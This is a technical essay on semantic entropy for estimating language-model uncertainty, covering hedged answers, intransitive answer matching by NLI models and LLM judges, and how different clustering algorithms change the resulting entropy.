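Suppose that five of ten samples answer "Paris" and the other five answer "probably Paris". If we group the hedged answers with the firm ones, there is one class and the entropy is zero, which doesn't reflect the doubt in half the answers. If we put the hedged answers in their own class, there are two classes of five and the entropy is log 2, or 0.693 nats. Five firm answers of "Paris" and five of "Lyon" would give the same entropy, even though all ten samples here name the same city.

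Splitting fails in another way when the doubt increases. If all ten answers are "probably Paris", they fall into one class whichever policy is used, and the entropy is zero again. The next table gives "Paris" a confidence of 1 and "probably Paris" an illustrative value of 0.7.

| Ten samples | Entropy, hedged and firm merged | Entropy, hedged and firm split | Content and confidence recorded separately |
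|---|---|---|---|
| Ten "Paris" | 0 | 0 | Paris 10 of 10, average confidence 1 |
| Five "Paris", five "probably Paris" | 0 | 0.693 | Paris 10 of 10, average confidence 0.85 |
| Ten "probably Paris" | 0 | 0 | Paris 10 of 10, average confidence 0.7 |
| Five "Paris", five "Lyon" | 0.693 | 0.693 | Paris 5, Lyon 5, average confidence 1 |

The answers become steadily more doubtful from the first row to the third. The merged score stays at zero, while the split score rises and then falls back. The split score measures how mixed the wording is, so it peaks when half the answers are hedged.

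Neither score captures the doubt, because semantic entropy depends on how often the model produces an answer, which may differ from its credence in that answer. Matta and colleagues use the term "sampling faithfulness" for the assumption that the two match, and observe that other researchers usually leave it unstated. If the hedge can be taken at face value, ten out of ten samples reading "probably Paris" would count against this assumption, because the model names Paris every time but expresses a credence well below 1.

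Recording content and confidence separately avoids the choice between merging and splitting. The program ignores hedges when it groups the answers, and separately scores how much confidence each one expresses. If a single number is needed, the program can use those scores to divide the probability between Paris and "somewhere else". In the second row, Paris would get 0.85 and "somewhere else" 0.15, which gives an entropy of 0.42. In the third row, the shares are 0.7 and 0.3, and the entropy is 0.61. These entropies are minimums, because "somewhere else" may cover several cities, but they do increase as the answers express more doubt.

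To score how confident an answer sounds, Yeh and colleagues have three small language models each rate its wording three times from 0 to 100, ignoring whether the answer is true. They fit a beta distribution, a curve over the values from 0 to 1, to the nine ratings. Its mean gives the typical impression, and its spread shows how much readers disagree about what a word like "probably" conveys. On a benchmark of statements rated by people, the models' ratings had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the human ratings. The test slightly favored the models, because their instructions included human ratings of common hedges from the same earlier work that supplied the benchmark.

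### Do models hedge when their samples disagree?

Hedges are worth recording only if they carry information. In a second 2024 paper, *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, Yona, Aharoni and Geva tested this by estimating how decisively an answer conveyed each claim and comparing that with the share of freshly sampled answers that did not contradict the claim. A model should hedge if it gives two contradictory answers equally often, but not if it always gives the same answer, so the measure penalises too much hedging as well as too little. They found that in models of the time, decisive wording was a weak sign that the model would give the same answer again.

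Work from 2026 supports the same conclusion with newer models and different measures. Yeh and colleagues tested five open models, including GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma-4-31B, on three question sets. They sampled 20 answers to each question, grouped them ignoring hedges, and took an answer from the largest group. A model then rewrote that answer with a hedge to match an estimate of confidence. One estimate came from the size of the largest group, so 14 matching answers out of 20 would give 0.7. Another came from the confidence that readers perceived in the original wording. Before the rewriting, they adjusted both estimates using questions with known answers.

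Hedges chosen from the group sizes were more accurate than those based on the original wording. They reduced calibration error, the gap between the confidence expressed and the share of answers that were right, by 50% on MMLU, 59% on SQuAD 2.0 and 45% on TruthfulQA, compared with 38%, 43% and 40% for hedges based on the wording. The original prompt asked for succinct answers and didn't invite hedging, so this comparison slightly favours the group sizes. But when Yeh and colleagues asked the models to hedge whenever they were uncertain, the answers were still less well calibrated than the rewritten ones.

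Stated probabilities did even worse in Matta and colleagues' study. They put 1,500 short factual questions to Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking, an open reasoning model, and after each answer asked it for the probability that the answer was correct. Most of the stated probabilities were close to 0 or 1. These probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.559, barely better than chance, compared with 0.825 for agreement among the samples. Since at most one of several rival answers can be right, their probabilities should add up to 1. The totals differed from 1 by 5.055 on average, which is possible only if the model often gave probabilities near 1 to many incompatible answers. It also sometimes gave very different probabilities to answers that it judged equivalent.

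Agreement among samples is also an imperfect standard, so a hedge that doesn't match it isn't necessarily wrong. Rewording a question changed the level of agreement by 0.163 on average. On 31% of two-step questions, samples agreed more on the full question than on the second step with the first step's answer supplied, although the second step alone should be at least as easy.

These findings support grouping "probably Paris" with "Paris", because a separate class for hedged answers would let unreliable wording change the entropy. They are also a reason not to convert "probably" into 0.7, as in the table above, without first checking how often the model is right when it uses the word. Training can make hedges even less reliable if it rewards them whether or not the model has reason to doubt.

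### Hedges that change the content

One objection to ignoring hedges is that some of them change the content. "About 1,300 metres" is true of more heights than "1,300 metres" read exactly. In a 1982 study of how doctors talk to each other, Prince, Frader and Bosk distinguished words like "about" and "sort of", which alter the claim, from phrases like "I think", which alter the speaker's commitment to it. People call both hedges, and a program told to ignore hedging might delete either. It could also turn "I doubt it was Paris" into "it was Paris", which is the opposite of what was meant.

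"It might be Paris" and "It might be Lyon" are compatible, and one careful person could say both. Without the hedges, the two answers contradict each other.

Someone who favours recording content and confidence separately can reply with a narrower instruction, to set aside only wording that affects how firmly an answer puts forward a candidate and keep wording that changes the candidate itself. Under this rule, "about" stays, and "I doubt it was Paris" counts as evidence against Paris. The two answers with "might" become two low-confidence candidates. They still fall into different classes, but their low confidence shows that neither answer ruled out the other city, which the bare names would not show.

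The reply works when the question asks for a place, a date or some other fact about the world. If someone asks "How likely is it that she was born in Paris?", "70%" and "90%" are different answers, and a program that ignored expressions of confidence would have nothing to compare.

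## Why can A match B and B match C when A does not match C?

Answers to "How likely is it that she was born in Paris?" can also form a chain. "70%" and "90%" are different answers, but few people use percentages precisely enough for "70%" and "71%" to mean different things. If we match "70%" with "71%", we should match "71%" with "72%" for the same reason. After twenty such steps we reach "90%", which doesn't match "70%" even though each answer matches the next.

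Strict entailment is transitive. If A entails B and B entails C, then B is true whenever A is, and C is true whenever B is, so A entails C. Mutual entailment is entailment in both directions, so it is transitive too. *A statistically consistent measure of Semantic Variability using Language Models* (Liu, 2025) gives essentially this proof for the relation "one is true if and only if the other is". So if A matches B and B matches C but A does not match C, the program must be using something other than strict mutual entailment, or applying it imperfectly.

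Even when equivalence is transitive, a program that misses some equivalent pairs can match A with B and B with C but not A with C. In formal mathematics, *SemantEq* (2026) defines when two statements are equivalent by listing the proof steps that may connect them, and includes a proof that this relation is transitive. The program that audits those steps certified 330 of 407 equivalent pairs and none of 104 non-equivalent ones. It could therefore certify A with B and B with C but find no acceptable proof for A with C. This gap is harmless because the equivalence of A and C follows from the two certified pairs. Programs that compare ordinary answers sometimes match answers that differ in meaning, so they can't safely infer a third match from two others.

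### One-way entailment counted as a match

The relaxed rule matches two answers if either entails the other. Even when every entailment judgement is correct, "Paris" and "Lyon" both match "France" because each entails it, but they don't match each other because neither entails the other.

One-way entailment is transitive, so a chain of answers can't fail if every entailment runs in the same direction. "Montmartre" entails "Paris" and "Paris" entails "France", so "Montmartre" entails "France". A chain can fail only if the direction changes at the middle answer. In the chain from "Paris" to "Lyon", both ends entail the middle answer. Both ends also entail the middle in the chain "Paris, in her aunt's flat", "Paris" and "Paris, in the middle of a heatwave", where the ends are compatible but still don't match.

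The middle answer can also entail both ends. "An American playwright" entails "an American" and "a playwright", so the relaxed rule matches it with each. The rule doesn't match "an American" with "a playwright", because neither entails the other. If the middle answer could be true, the two ends can't contradict each other, so the rule's check for contradictions has no effect.

### Likely inference instead of certain inference

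NLI models learn from human judgements about whether one text follows from another, and people rarely insist on certainty. In their influential 2005 shared task on textual entailment, Dagan, Glickman and Magnini counted one text as entailing another if a typical reader of the first would infer that the second was most likely true. Annotators for later and much larger collections, such as MultiNLI, were asked for sentences that were definitely true given the first text, but they still filled in a great deal from common sense. Kuhn and colleagues' NLI model was trained on MultiNLI.

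Likely inference isn't transitive. Any penguin is a bird, and a bird can most likely fly, but a penguin can't. Requiring the inference to be likely in both directions rules out this example, since most birds aren't penguins. Chains of matches can still fail, though more gradually.

To see how, number some equally likely circumstances, and suppose that three answers are true in the following cases:

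| Answer | Cases where it is true |
|---|---|
| A | 1 to 100 |
| B | 6 to 105 |
| C | 11 to 110 |

Suppose one answer "likely entails" another if the second is true in at least 92% of the cases where the first is, and two answers match if each likely entails the other. A, B and C are each true in 100 cases. A and B share 95 of their cases, and B and C also share 95, so both pairs match. A and C share only 90, so they don't match.

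Changing the threshold changes which chains fail, but only a threshold of 100% prevents failures altogether. At 0.89, A matches C, but a fourth answer, true in cases 16 to 115, shares 85 cases with A and so matches C without matching A. At 0.96, A no longer matches B and B no longer matches C, but a chain of answers shifted by three cases instead of five would still fail, because neighbours would share 97 cases and the ends only 94. At 100%, answers that match in both directions must be true in exactly the same cases.

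When answers are true in equal numbers of cases, the exceptions from two steps can at most add up. If A is true and C is false, then either B is false, which is an exception to the step from A to B, or B is true, which is an exception to the step from B to C. So if each step allows 8% exceptions, the two together allow at most 16%. Over a longer chain, the exceptions can keep adding up until the last answer contradicts the first. If A is true in cases 1 to 100 and each step shifts that range up by five, then after twenty steps the answer is true only in cases 101 to 200, where A is false.

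Some programs use a threshold of this kind. *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward* (Hu, Dai et al., 2026) trains a model to search for documents by rewarding searches that make the correct answer more probable. To group the model's answers, it matches two answers when an NLI model's probability of entailment is above a set level in both directions. This probability is the NLI model's confidence in a label, not a share of possible cases, so the numbers above are only an analogy. But a pair just above the threshold still counts the same as a pair far above it, so A can barely match B, and B barely match C, while A and C fall below the threshold.

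### Answers that are close enough

Numerical answers often need some tolerance. Suppose the question is how many people attended a launch, and two figures match if the larger is at most 5% above the smaller. 520 is 4% above 500, and 540 is 3.8% above 520, so both pairs match. But 540 is 8% above 500, so those two figures don't match.

The sorites paradox, which ancient writers attributed to Eubulides of Miletus, has the same pattern. Taking one grain from a heap of sand seems to leave a heap. If it always does, then removing grains one at a time should still leave a heap when only one grain remains. Philosophers disagree about where this reasoning fails. Timothy Williamson has argued that one grain makes the difference, although nobody can know which. Others hold that each step is slightly less than fully true and that the small shortfalls add up. Either way, being too similar to tell apart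 is not a transitive relation.

In 1956 the mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce studied the same problem in people's preferences. He imagined 401 cups of coffee, the first with one cube of sugar and each of the others with a hundredth of a cube more than the last. Someone who prefers one cube to five will prefer the first cup to the last but have no preference between any two neighbouring cups. Luce's theory of semiorders describes preferences like these. In the simplest form of the theory, each item has a number, and one item clearly exceeds another only if its number is greater by more than a fixed unit. Items within a unit of each other match, and this matching isn't transitive, although "clearly exceeds" is.

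The 5% rule fits this form if we take logarithms and use the logarithm of 1.05 as the unit. "500" and "520" are then about 0.8 units apart, as are "520" and "540", so both pairs are within the tolerance of 1 unit. But "500" and "540" are about 1.6 units apart, so they don't match.

In a semiorder, A can't clearly exceed B, B clearly exceed C and C clearly exceed A, because A's value would then have to be greater than itself. If a judge's verdicts contain such a cycle, tolerance alone can't be the cause.

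Matching becomes transitive if the program rounds every figure to the nearest 50 and matches those that come out equal. But "524" then becomes 500 and "526" becomes 550, so two nearly identical answers don't match. This kind of split is unavoidable, because any transitive rule that separates "500" from "540" must also separate "520" from at least one of them.

### Errors and changes of context

Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that their comparison rule isn't strictly transitive. The NLI model makes some mistakes, and they describe the procedure as "slightly 'soft'" because it sometimes matches answers that are not quite equivalent. As a result, there may be more than one way to divide the answers into classes. They say this hasn't caused a noticeable problem in practice, since the equivalences usually look clear-cut when they inspect the output, but that future methods could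 improve on it.

Their hand checks give this reply some support, with accuracies of 92.7% on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA (95.3% in another part of the paper), where the model answers from a passage. The fall to 61% came at a temperature of 1.5, which is extreme given that their uncertainty measure worked best at 0.5.

But these figures are for single pairs, and checking transitivity takes three comparisons. If errors were independent, all three verdicts would be correct about 80% of the time at 92.7% accuracy, 87% at 95.5% and 23% at 61%. Not every error causes a transitivity failure, because a failure requires exactly two matches. If the program wrongly rejects two of the three pairs among equivalent answers, only one match remains. Even so, these accuracy levels could allow a fair number of failures.

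The procedure also makes failures hard to notice. To save time, Kuhn and colleagues compare each new answer with only one member of each existing class, on the grounds that equivalence is transitive. If B joins A's class and C is then compared with A alone, the program never checks whether C matches B. Inspecting the finished classes can reveal an obviously bad grouping, but not how often transitivity fails.

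NLI models have long broken logical laws simpler than transitivity. *Adversarially Regularising Neural NLI Models to Integrate Logical Background Knowledge* (2018) tested whether three models predicted that a sentence entails itself. Two almost always did, but the third failed 24% of the time. One of the models also tended to predict that longer sentences entail shorter ones. With the relaxed rule, a bias like this could match one short answer with many long ones that don't match each other.

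Language models make similar mistakes. In *Math Natural Language Inference* (2025), 49 of 495 contradiction verdicts on pairs of mathematical statements changed when the two statements were swapped. If one statement contradicts another, the second also contradicts the first, so at least one of the two verdicts was wrong in each of the 49 cases.

A can match B and B can match C without A matching C, even when each pair is judged correctly, because the basis of comparison can change from one pair to the next. The psychologist Amos Tversky gave an example in 1977. Jamaica is similar to Cuba in geography, and Cuba was similar to Russia in politics, but Jamaica and Russia weren't similar at all.

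The same thing can happen with "Paris, Texas", "Paris" and "Paris, France". A judge may reasonably read "Paris" as the town in Texas when comparing it with "Paris, Texas", and as the French capital when comparing it with "Paris, France". Even the strict rule could then match "Paris" with both. The proof that entailment is transitive doesn't apply, because it assumes that the middle answer means the same thing in both comparisons. *Contextual Relevance and Adaptive Sampling for LLM-Based Document Reranking* (2025) gives a related explanation for intransitive judgements in document search, where a document can be relevant to a difficult query in several valid ways.

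### A measure of failure

Write i ~ j if a program matches answers i and j. A chain consists of three different answers where i ~ j and j ~ k. The failure rate is the share of chains whose ends don't match:

F = (chains i ~ j, j ~ k where i and k do not match) / (all chains i ~ j, j ~ k)

Three answers that all match each other make three chains, because each answer can be the middle one. In network analysis, 1 − F is called the global clustering coefficient.

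Suppose that ten samples contain "Paris" five times, "Lyon" four times and "France" once, and the program applies the relaxed rule without error. There are 110 chains, and 20 of them fail, so F is 0.18. All 20 have "France" in the middle, so F would be zero without that one answer.

A low failure rate doesn't make a program accurate. F is zero for a program that matches every answer with every other, however wrong its verdicts are. F also ignores the length of a chain. If each answer in a row matches only its neighbours, F is 1 whether the row has three answers or twenty-one. *Comparison research on binary relations based on transitive degrees and cluster degrees* (2022) proposes a measure that does reflect length. For each item, the measure divides the number of items that item matches, here including itself, by the number it can reach through chains of matches. For the answer at the end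 of the row, the result is 2/3 with three answers and 2/21 with twenty-one.

*TransClean* (2025), a paper on matching database records from several sources, uses a simpler test. A group of records connected by matches is consistent only if the program matches every pair in it. The test identifies the groups that need checking but does not give a rate.

### What pairwise errors would do to chains

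We can estimate F for some language models from Liu's experiments. He generated sentences listing the hobbies of an imaginary man called John. Two sentences meant the same if they listed the same hobbies, in any order. Six models then judged pairs of sentences. For each model, Liu reports p, the share of same-meaning pairs it matched, and q, the share of different-meaning pairs it wrongly matched.

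If the errors are independent, a chain of three sentences with the same meaning fails with probability 1 − p, the chance that the model misses the match between A and C. When the sentences have different meanings, false matches cause failures too. The last two columns of this table give the expected number of failed chains divided by the expected number of chains, calculated from Liu's values of p and q assuming independent errors.

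| Judge | p | q | F, ten answers with one meaning | F, two meanings with five answers each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jamba 1.5 Mini | 0.96 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.31 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.87 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.30 |
| Phi-3.5 | 0.67 | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Command R | 0.61 | 0.05 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| Ministral 3B | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.01 | 0.13 |
| Llama 3.2 | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

Even a low rate of false matches can lead to many failed chains. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrongly matches only 7% of pairs that differ in meaning, but when the answers have two meanings, these matches are involved in about two-thirds of its failed chains. A false match connects a sentence to one member of the other group, and the sentence then usually fails to match the rest of that group. Ministral has the lowest failure rates because it wrongly matches 77% of the pairs that differ.

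These are old, mostly small models, and the hobby lists were probably harder to compare than short factual answers. The assumption that errors are independent is also doubtful. A judge that can't distinguish KRAS G12C from KRAS G12D will match them every time, which puts both in one class without violating transitivity. Repeated mistakes of this kind would make F lower than the table suggests without making the verdicts any better.

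### Measured rates in NLI models

Li, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models*, measured failures directly. They drew 100,000 sets of three captions (P, H and Z) from a collection of photo descriptions, ran NLI models on the pairs, and checked the verdicts against four rules. One is that entailment is transitive. Another is that if P entails H and H contradicts Z, then P contradicts Z. The other two exclude certain verdicts on P and Z when the verdict on P and H is neutral.

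Models based on BERT, a leading language model of the time, broke a rule in 14.8% to 17.5% of the sets where at least one applied. These percentages pool all four rules, so they aren't values of F, and the rate for a single rule could be much higher. One BERT model broke the rule about P, H and Z in about 46% of the cases where it applied, although it scored about 90% on a standard NLI test.

Li and colleagues give an example from another model. It labeled "John is on a train to Berlin" as entailing "John is traveling to Berlin", and the second sentence as contradicting "John is having lunch in Berlin", but it found no contradiction between the train and lunch sentences. The rules hold under strict logic, but these models learned a looser kind of inference, so some violations may not have been mistakes by the standards of their training data.

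*Exploring Transitivity in Neural NLI Models through Veridicality* (2021) suggests why such models fail. The tests combined two steps, such as inferring "Ann is in Paris" from "Jo knows that Ann is in Paris", and then drawing a further conclusion from "Ann is in Paris". The models were over 80% accurate on each step separately. On the combined inference, they seemed to rely on how much it resembled the first kind of step in their training data, without working through both steps, so they could accept a conclusion even when the second step didn't follow.

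### Measured rates in language-model judges

Published rates of intransitivity for recent language models often come from judgements of quality. These are indirect evidence about judgements of meaning, because it may be easier for a model to tell whether two answers name the same city than to tell which of two essays is better. The closest equivalent to judging that two answers mean the same is a tie, where a judge rates two responses as equally good.

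In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) had models compare responses to 580 questions from two standard benchmarks. They counted a violation when A tied with B and B tied with C but A and C didn't tie, and also when preferences contradicted each other, as in a cycle. Most violations involved ties. The next table shows the share of sets of four responses with at least one violation of either kind, before and after the researchers changed how they combined the judge's verdicts.

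| Judge | Original method | Revised method |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 32.42% | 8.07% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.26% | 3.79% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 7.23% | 1.94% |
| GPT-4o | 11.70% | 2.83% |

A set of four contains four sets of three, so GPT-4o's original rate per set of three must be between 2.9% and 11.7%. Many sets of three contain no chain of ties, so the share of chains that fail is probably higher than that rate.

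The improvement came from combining the judge's verdicts differently, not from a better judge. The original method showed the judge each pair in both orders and counted any disagreement between the two verdicts as a tie. Many ties must therefore have been pairs on which the verdict changed with the order. The revised method adds up the judge's probabilities for each verdict across both orders and picks the verdict with the highest total. Using both orders this way could also help with judgements of meaning. But the revised method was designed to break ties, and fewer ties leave fewer chains of ties in which transitivity can fail. A program that compares meanings needs to keep its matches, so we can't expect the same improvement there.

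A judge can also prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. In *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), which tested judges on long answers to questions, GPT-4o's preferences formed such cycles in 4.7% of cases, compared with 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. Tolerance can't explain these cycles, so they must reflect errors or changes in what the judge was comparing. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) cites evidence that intransitive preferences are more common when the items are close in quality, where a small inconsistency is enough to reverse a verdict.

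The average failure rate can also be low even when a few cases are very bad. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) examined four judges' preferences among eight summaries of each of 30 documents. Depending on the judge, between 33% and 50% of the documents had at least one cycle. Cycles were rare overall, but on the worst document 17 of the 56 sets of three summaries (30.4%) formed one. Similarly, chains of matching answers might rarely fail on most questions but fail often on a few, and the uncertainty scores for those few could be badly wrong.

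### What a better classifier would fix

Stronger judges tend to be more consistent. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found fewer intransitive preferences with GPT-4o than with the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. But in Wang and colleagues' tests, a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained for reasoning had violations in 44.61% of sets of four, more than twice the rate of the ordinary version. They suspect that training on mathematics damaged its ability to judge.

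Classifier errors cause some failures of transitivity, and more training data of the usual kind may not be enough to remove them. When Li and colleagues increased the labelled data from 5% of the training set to all of it, violations of the transitivity rules hardly changed. Adding a penalty during training for sets of verdicts that broke the rules did help. The penalty needs no human labels, and a model trained with it on 1% of the labelled data was much more consistent than ordinary models trained on all of it.

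Even with a perfect classifier, transitivity would still fail under the relaxed rule and with numerical tolerance, because "Paris" does entail "France" and "520" is within 5% of "500". Failures caused by changes of context would also remain as long as the classifier saw one pair at a time. Preventing them would require settling which Paris each answer means before comparing any answers.

If the classifier is judged on likely inference, meaning what people would normally infer, a perfect classifier would reproduce the failures of transitivity in human judgement. A standard of strict certainty would remove those failures, but it would also rule out many matches that people accept without hesitation.

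People don't agree on a single standard either. *Lost in Inference* (2024) replaced the original labels of some NLI examples with the majority label from a much larger group of annotators. This changed 32% of the labels for the MultiNLI examples and 25% for those from SNLI, another large collection. The examples came from ChaosNLI, which concentrates on cases where the original annotators were divided. The figures therefore overstate the disagreement in the full collections, but borderline answers are also where chains of matches tend to break.

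Penalising inconsistency could even hide failures of transitivity that aren't errors. For "500", "520" and "540", the penalty would push a model either to match "500" with "540" or to stop matching "520" with one of the other two. The verdicts would be consistent, but at least one would break the 5% rule.

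## What do clustering methods do when matches are not transitive?

When "France" matches both "Paris" and "Lyon" but the two cities don't match each other, any clustering method must contradict at least one of these three judgments. Which judgments it contradicts can change the entropy from zero to more than half of the maximum. In the algorithm that Kuhn and colleagues introduced with semantic entropy, this is arbitrary because it depends on the order of the answers.

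### The greedy algorithm

Kuhn and colleagues sort the answers one at a time using a greedy algorithm, meaning one that never revises a decision.

1. The first answer starts the first class.
2. The program compares the next answer with the first member of each existing class.
3. If the two match, the new answer joins that class.
4. If the new answer matches none of the first members, it starts a class of its own.
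5. The program repeats steps 2 to 4 until no answers are left.

The program relies on transitivity when it compares a new answer with only one member of a class. If matching is transitive, the answer should match either every member or none. Transitivity also lets the program stop at the first match. If an answer matched the first members of two classes, those two members would match each other, and the program would already have put them in the same class.

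Ten answers form 45 pairs, and comparing each pair takes two runs of the NLI model. The greedy algorithm makes only nine comparisons if all ten answers match, 13 if they form two classes of five, and the full 45 if no two match.

The saving was small for Kuhn and colleagues, whose NLI model could compare a pair in less time than the main model took to generate one token. It matters more when a large language model compares the answers. *Functional Entropy* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) measured the uncertainty of models that write computer code, using Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash to judge whether two programs do the same thing. Sorting eleven programs took between 10 and 55 calls to the judge. When GPT-4o wrote database queries, ten samples cost about $0.41 per problem and sorting added at most $0.02. When the much cheaper Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite wrote Python, ten samples cost $0.005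 and sorting added between $0.01 and $0.05.

### Three answers in six orders

The relaxed rule, which accepts one-way entailment, violates the assumption behind these shortcuts. Suppose "France" comes first. "Paris" matches it and joins its class. "Lyon" also matches "France" and joins, and the program never compares "Lyon" with "Paris". All three answers are in one class, so the entropy is zero.

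If "Paris" comes first, "France" joins its class, but "Lyon" doesn't match "Paris" and starts a second class. The order of the other two doesn't matter.

| First answer | Classes | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| France | Paris, France and Lyon together | 0 |
| Paris | Paris with France; Lyon alone | 0.637 |
| Lyon | Lyon with France; Paris alone | 0.637 |
| Any of them, under the strict rule | Three separate classes | 1.099 |

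The same three answers can therefore look completely certain or fairly uncertain, depending on their order. Two of the six possible orders give zero and the other four give 0.637. The model's answers are random draws, so their order carries no information about where the woman was born.

With more answers, the effect is rarer but just as large. Suppose a model answers "Paris" five times, "Lyon" four times and "France" once. If "Paris" comes first, the classes have six and four members and the entropy is 0.673. If "Lyon" comes first, both classes have five members and the entropy is 0.693. One of these two cases occurs in nine random orders out of ten. In the tenth, "France" comes first, all ten answers fall into one class, and the entropy is zero, although the model split almost evenly between two cities.

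One remedy, used by Bouchard and colleagues, is to start clustering with the answer that the system will give the user. If that answer is "France", both cities support it, and an entropy of zero is reasonable. If it is "Paris", "Lyon" contradicts it, and an entropy of 0.637 reflects some doubt. The first class then has a clear meaning because it contains the answers that match what the user sees. The remaining classes can still depend on order. If the system's answer is "Rome", the other three answers form one class or two depending on which of them comes first.

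### An answer that matches two classes

Suppose the program reads "Paris", "Lyon" and "France" in that order. It puts each city in its own class, and "France" then matches both. A program that stops at the first match puts "France" with "Paris", but some published pseudocode would do something else.

The pseudocode in Kuhn and colleagues' appendix has no instruction to stop after a match. Read literally, it adds "France" to both classes and then gives it a class of its own. The three classes would contain 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3 of the answers, a total of 5/3, so these shares can't be probabilities. This is surely a slip in the printed version, because the pseudocode would also give "It's Paris" an extra class after adding it to the class of "Paris", and according to a comment beside the last step, that step is for answers with a distinct meaning. Still, anyone implementing the pseudocode would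 have to decide where to stop. Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge that the classes might depend on the order of comparisons.

A different slip appears in *Propaganda AI* (2025), where Min, Pham and colleagues audit models for unusually uniform answers on sensitive topics such as vaccination and immigration. Each answer that has no class yet starts one, and the program then looks through all the later answers for matches. They describe the program as considering only unassigned answers and never changing an assignment, but their pseudocode doesn't check whether a later answer already has a class. As a result, "France" would first join "Paris" and then move to "Lyon", ending up with its last match instead of its first.

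With three answers, the entropy is 0.637 whether the method stops at the first match or uses the last. But with eight answers of "Paris", one of "Lyon" and one of "France", arriving in that order, stopping at the first match gives classes of nine and one and an entropy of 0.325, while using the last match gives classes of eight and two and an entropy of 0.500. Both papers use the strict rule, under which a perfect judge would never match "France" with either city. In their experiments, an answer could therefore match two classes only if the judge made a mistake or interpreted an answer differently in different comparisons.

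### Closing every chain

Other methods compare all the pairs before forming any classes, so the order of the answers doesn't matter, except perhaps for breaking ties. The next table shows the results of applying several of these methods to the relaxed rule's verdicts, assuming the verdicts are free of errors.

| Method | "Paris", "France", "Lyon" | Five "Paris", four "Lyon", one "France" |
|---|---|---|
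| Greedy algorithm | 0 or 0.637 | 0, 0.673 or 0.693 |
| Connected components | 0 | 0 |
| Fewest groups in which all members match | 0.637 | 0.673 or 0.693 |
| Correlation clustering | 0 or 0.637 | 0.673 |
| Spectral clustering into two classes | 0.637 | 0.673 |
| Strict rule, for comparison | 1.099 | 0.943 |

The simplest of these methods links every two answers that match and puts answers in the same class, called a connected component, if a chain of links connects them. Hu and colleagues use this method. Gautam, Riegler and Halvorsen (2025) also use it in *HEDGE*, a toolkit for detecting false answers to questions about images, which they tested on medical images.

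Connected-components clustering makes matching transitive by treating any two answers linked by a chain of matches as a match. "Paris" and "Lyon" end up together because both match "France". The result doesn't depend on the order of the answers, but it is always wrong about the two cities, whereas the greedy algorithm is wrong about them only when "France" comes first.

Drawing more samples makes this worse, although it usually makes an entropy estimate more accurate. Suppose a model divides its answers almost equally between "Paris" and "Lyon" but says "France" 2% of the time. A single "France" joins all the answers into one cluster, which reduces the estimated entropy to zero. The chance of drawing at least one "France" is 18% with ten samples and 87% with a hundred.

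False matches have the same effect. In Liu's experiments, GPT-3.5 Turbo wrongly matched 7% of pairs that differed in meaning. Two groups of five answers form 25 cross-group pairs, so if errors are independent, the chance of at least one false match is 84%. One is almost always enough to join the groups. Gautam and colleagues sort especially large sets, made up of one low-temperature answer, n answers to the original image and n answers to distorted versions of it. They found that n of about 10 to 15 worked well, which gives 21 to 31 answers and 210 to 465 pairs that could be falsely matched.

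They also filter out contradictions, but this doesn't solve the problem. A filter that checks only the pair being joined would block a direct link between "Paris" and "Lyon" but could still let them into the same group through "France". A filter that checks whole groups would prevent that, but the result would again depend on order, because whichever of "Paris" and "Lyon" was joined with "France" first would keep the other out.

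Gautam and colleagues' other version replaces entailment with a similarity score between numerical representations of the answers. It links answers whose similarity is above a threshold, or links each answer to its nearest neighbours, and again treats each connected component as a class. With nearest-neighbour links, no answer can form a class by itself, however unusual it is. Gautam and colleagues choose the threshold that best separates hallucinated answers from the rest. This may improve detection, but the threshold no longer represents a judgement about which answers mean the same.

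Hu and colleagues reward a model's searches for raising the probability of the class that contains the correct answer, so a bad merge affects what the model learns. If a chain of matches joins "Paris" and "Lyon" and the correct answer is "Paris", probability assigned to "Lyon" also counts as correct. A misleading document could then move the model from "Paris" to "Lyon" without reducing this part of the reward, although the system separately rewards a correct final answer.

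### Requiring every pair to match

The opposite approach allows a group only if all its members match each other, so "Paris" and "Lyon" can never share one. "France" could go with either city, but putting it in both groups would make the groups' shares of the answers add up to 4/3, so the program has to put it in just one. With three answers the choice is arbitrary, although the entropy is 0.637 either way.

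This method protects best against false matches but is the most sensitive to missed ones. GPT-3.5 Turbo matched 87% of Liu's same-meaning pairs. If its errors are independent, ten answers with the same meaning would stay in one group only 0.2% of the time, because all 45 pairs must match. The greedy algorithm would keep them together 29% of the time, because it needs only the nine matches with the first answer. Connected components would almost always keep them together, but they give the least protection against false matches.

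### Overruling as few verdicts as possible

Correlation clustering, which Nikhil Bansal, Avrim Blum and Shuchi Chawla introduced in 2002, looks for the division into classes that violates the fewest verdicts. A verdict is violated when two answers that match are in different classes, or when two that don't match are in the same class. Both kinds of error count equally. Finding the best division is hard for large sets, but ten answers can be divided in only 115,975 ways, so a computer can try them all.

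This works well when errors in the verdicts are scattered. If there is one false match between two groups of five answers, keeping the groups apart contradicts one verdict and merging them contradicts 24, so they stay apart. With GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of missed matches, ten answers with the same meaning would stay in one class about 97% of the time.

In the birthplace example, however, all three verdicts are correct under the relaxed rule. Putting all three answers in one class violates one verdict, and so does grouping "France" with only one of the cities. Correlation clustering therefore has a three-way tie, with an entropy of zero for the single class and 0.637 for the other two solutions. Giving contradictions more weight than ordinary non-matches would rule out the single class.

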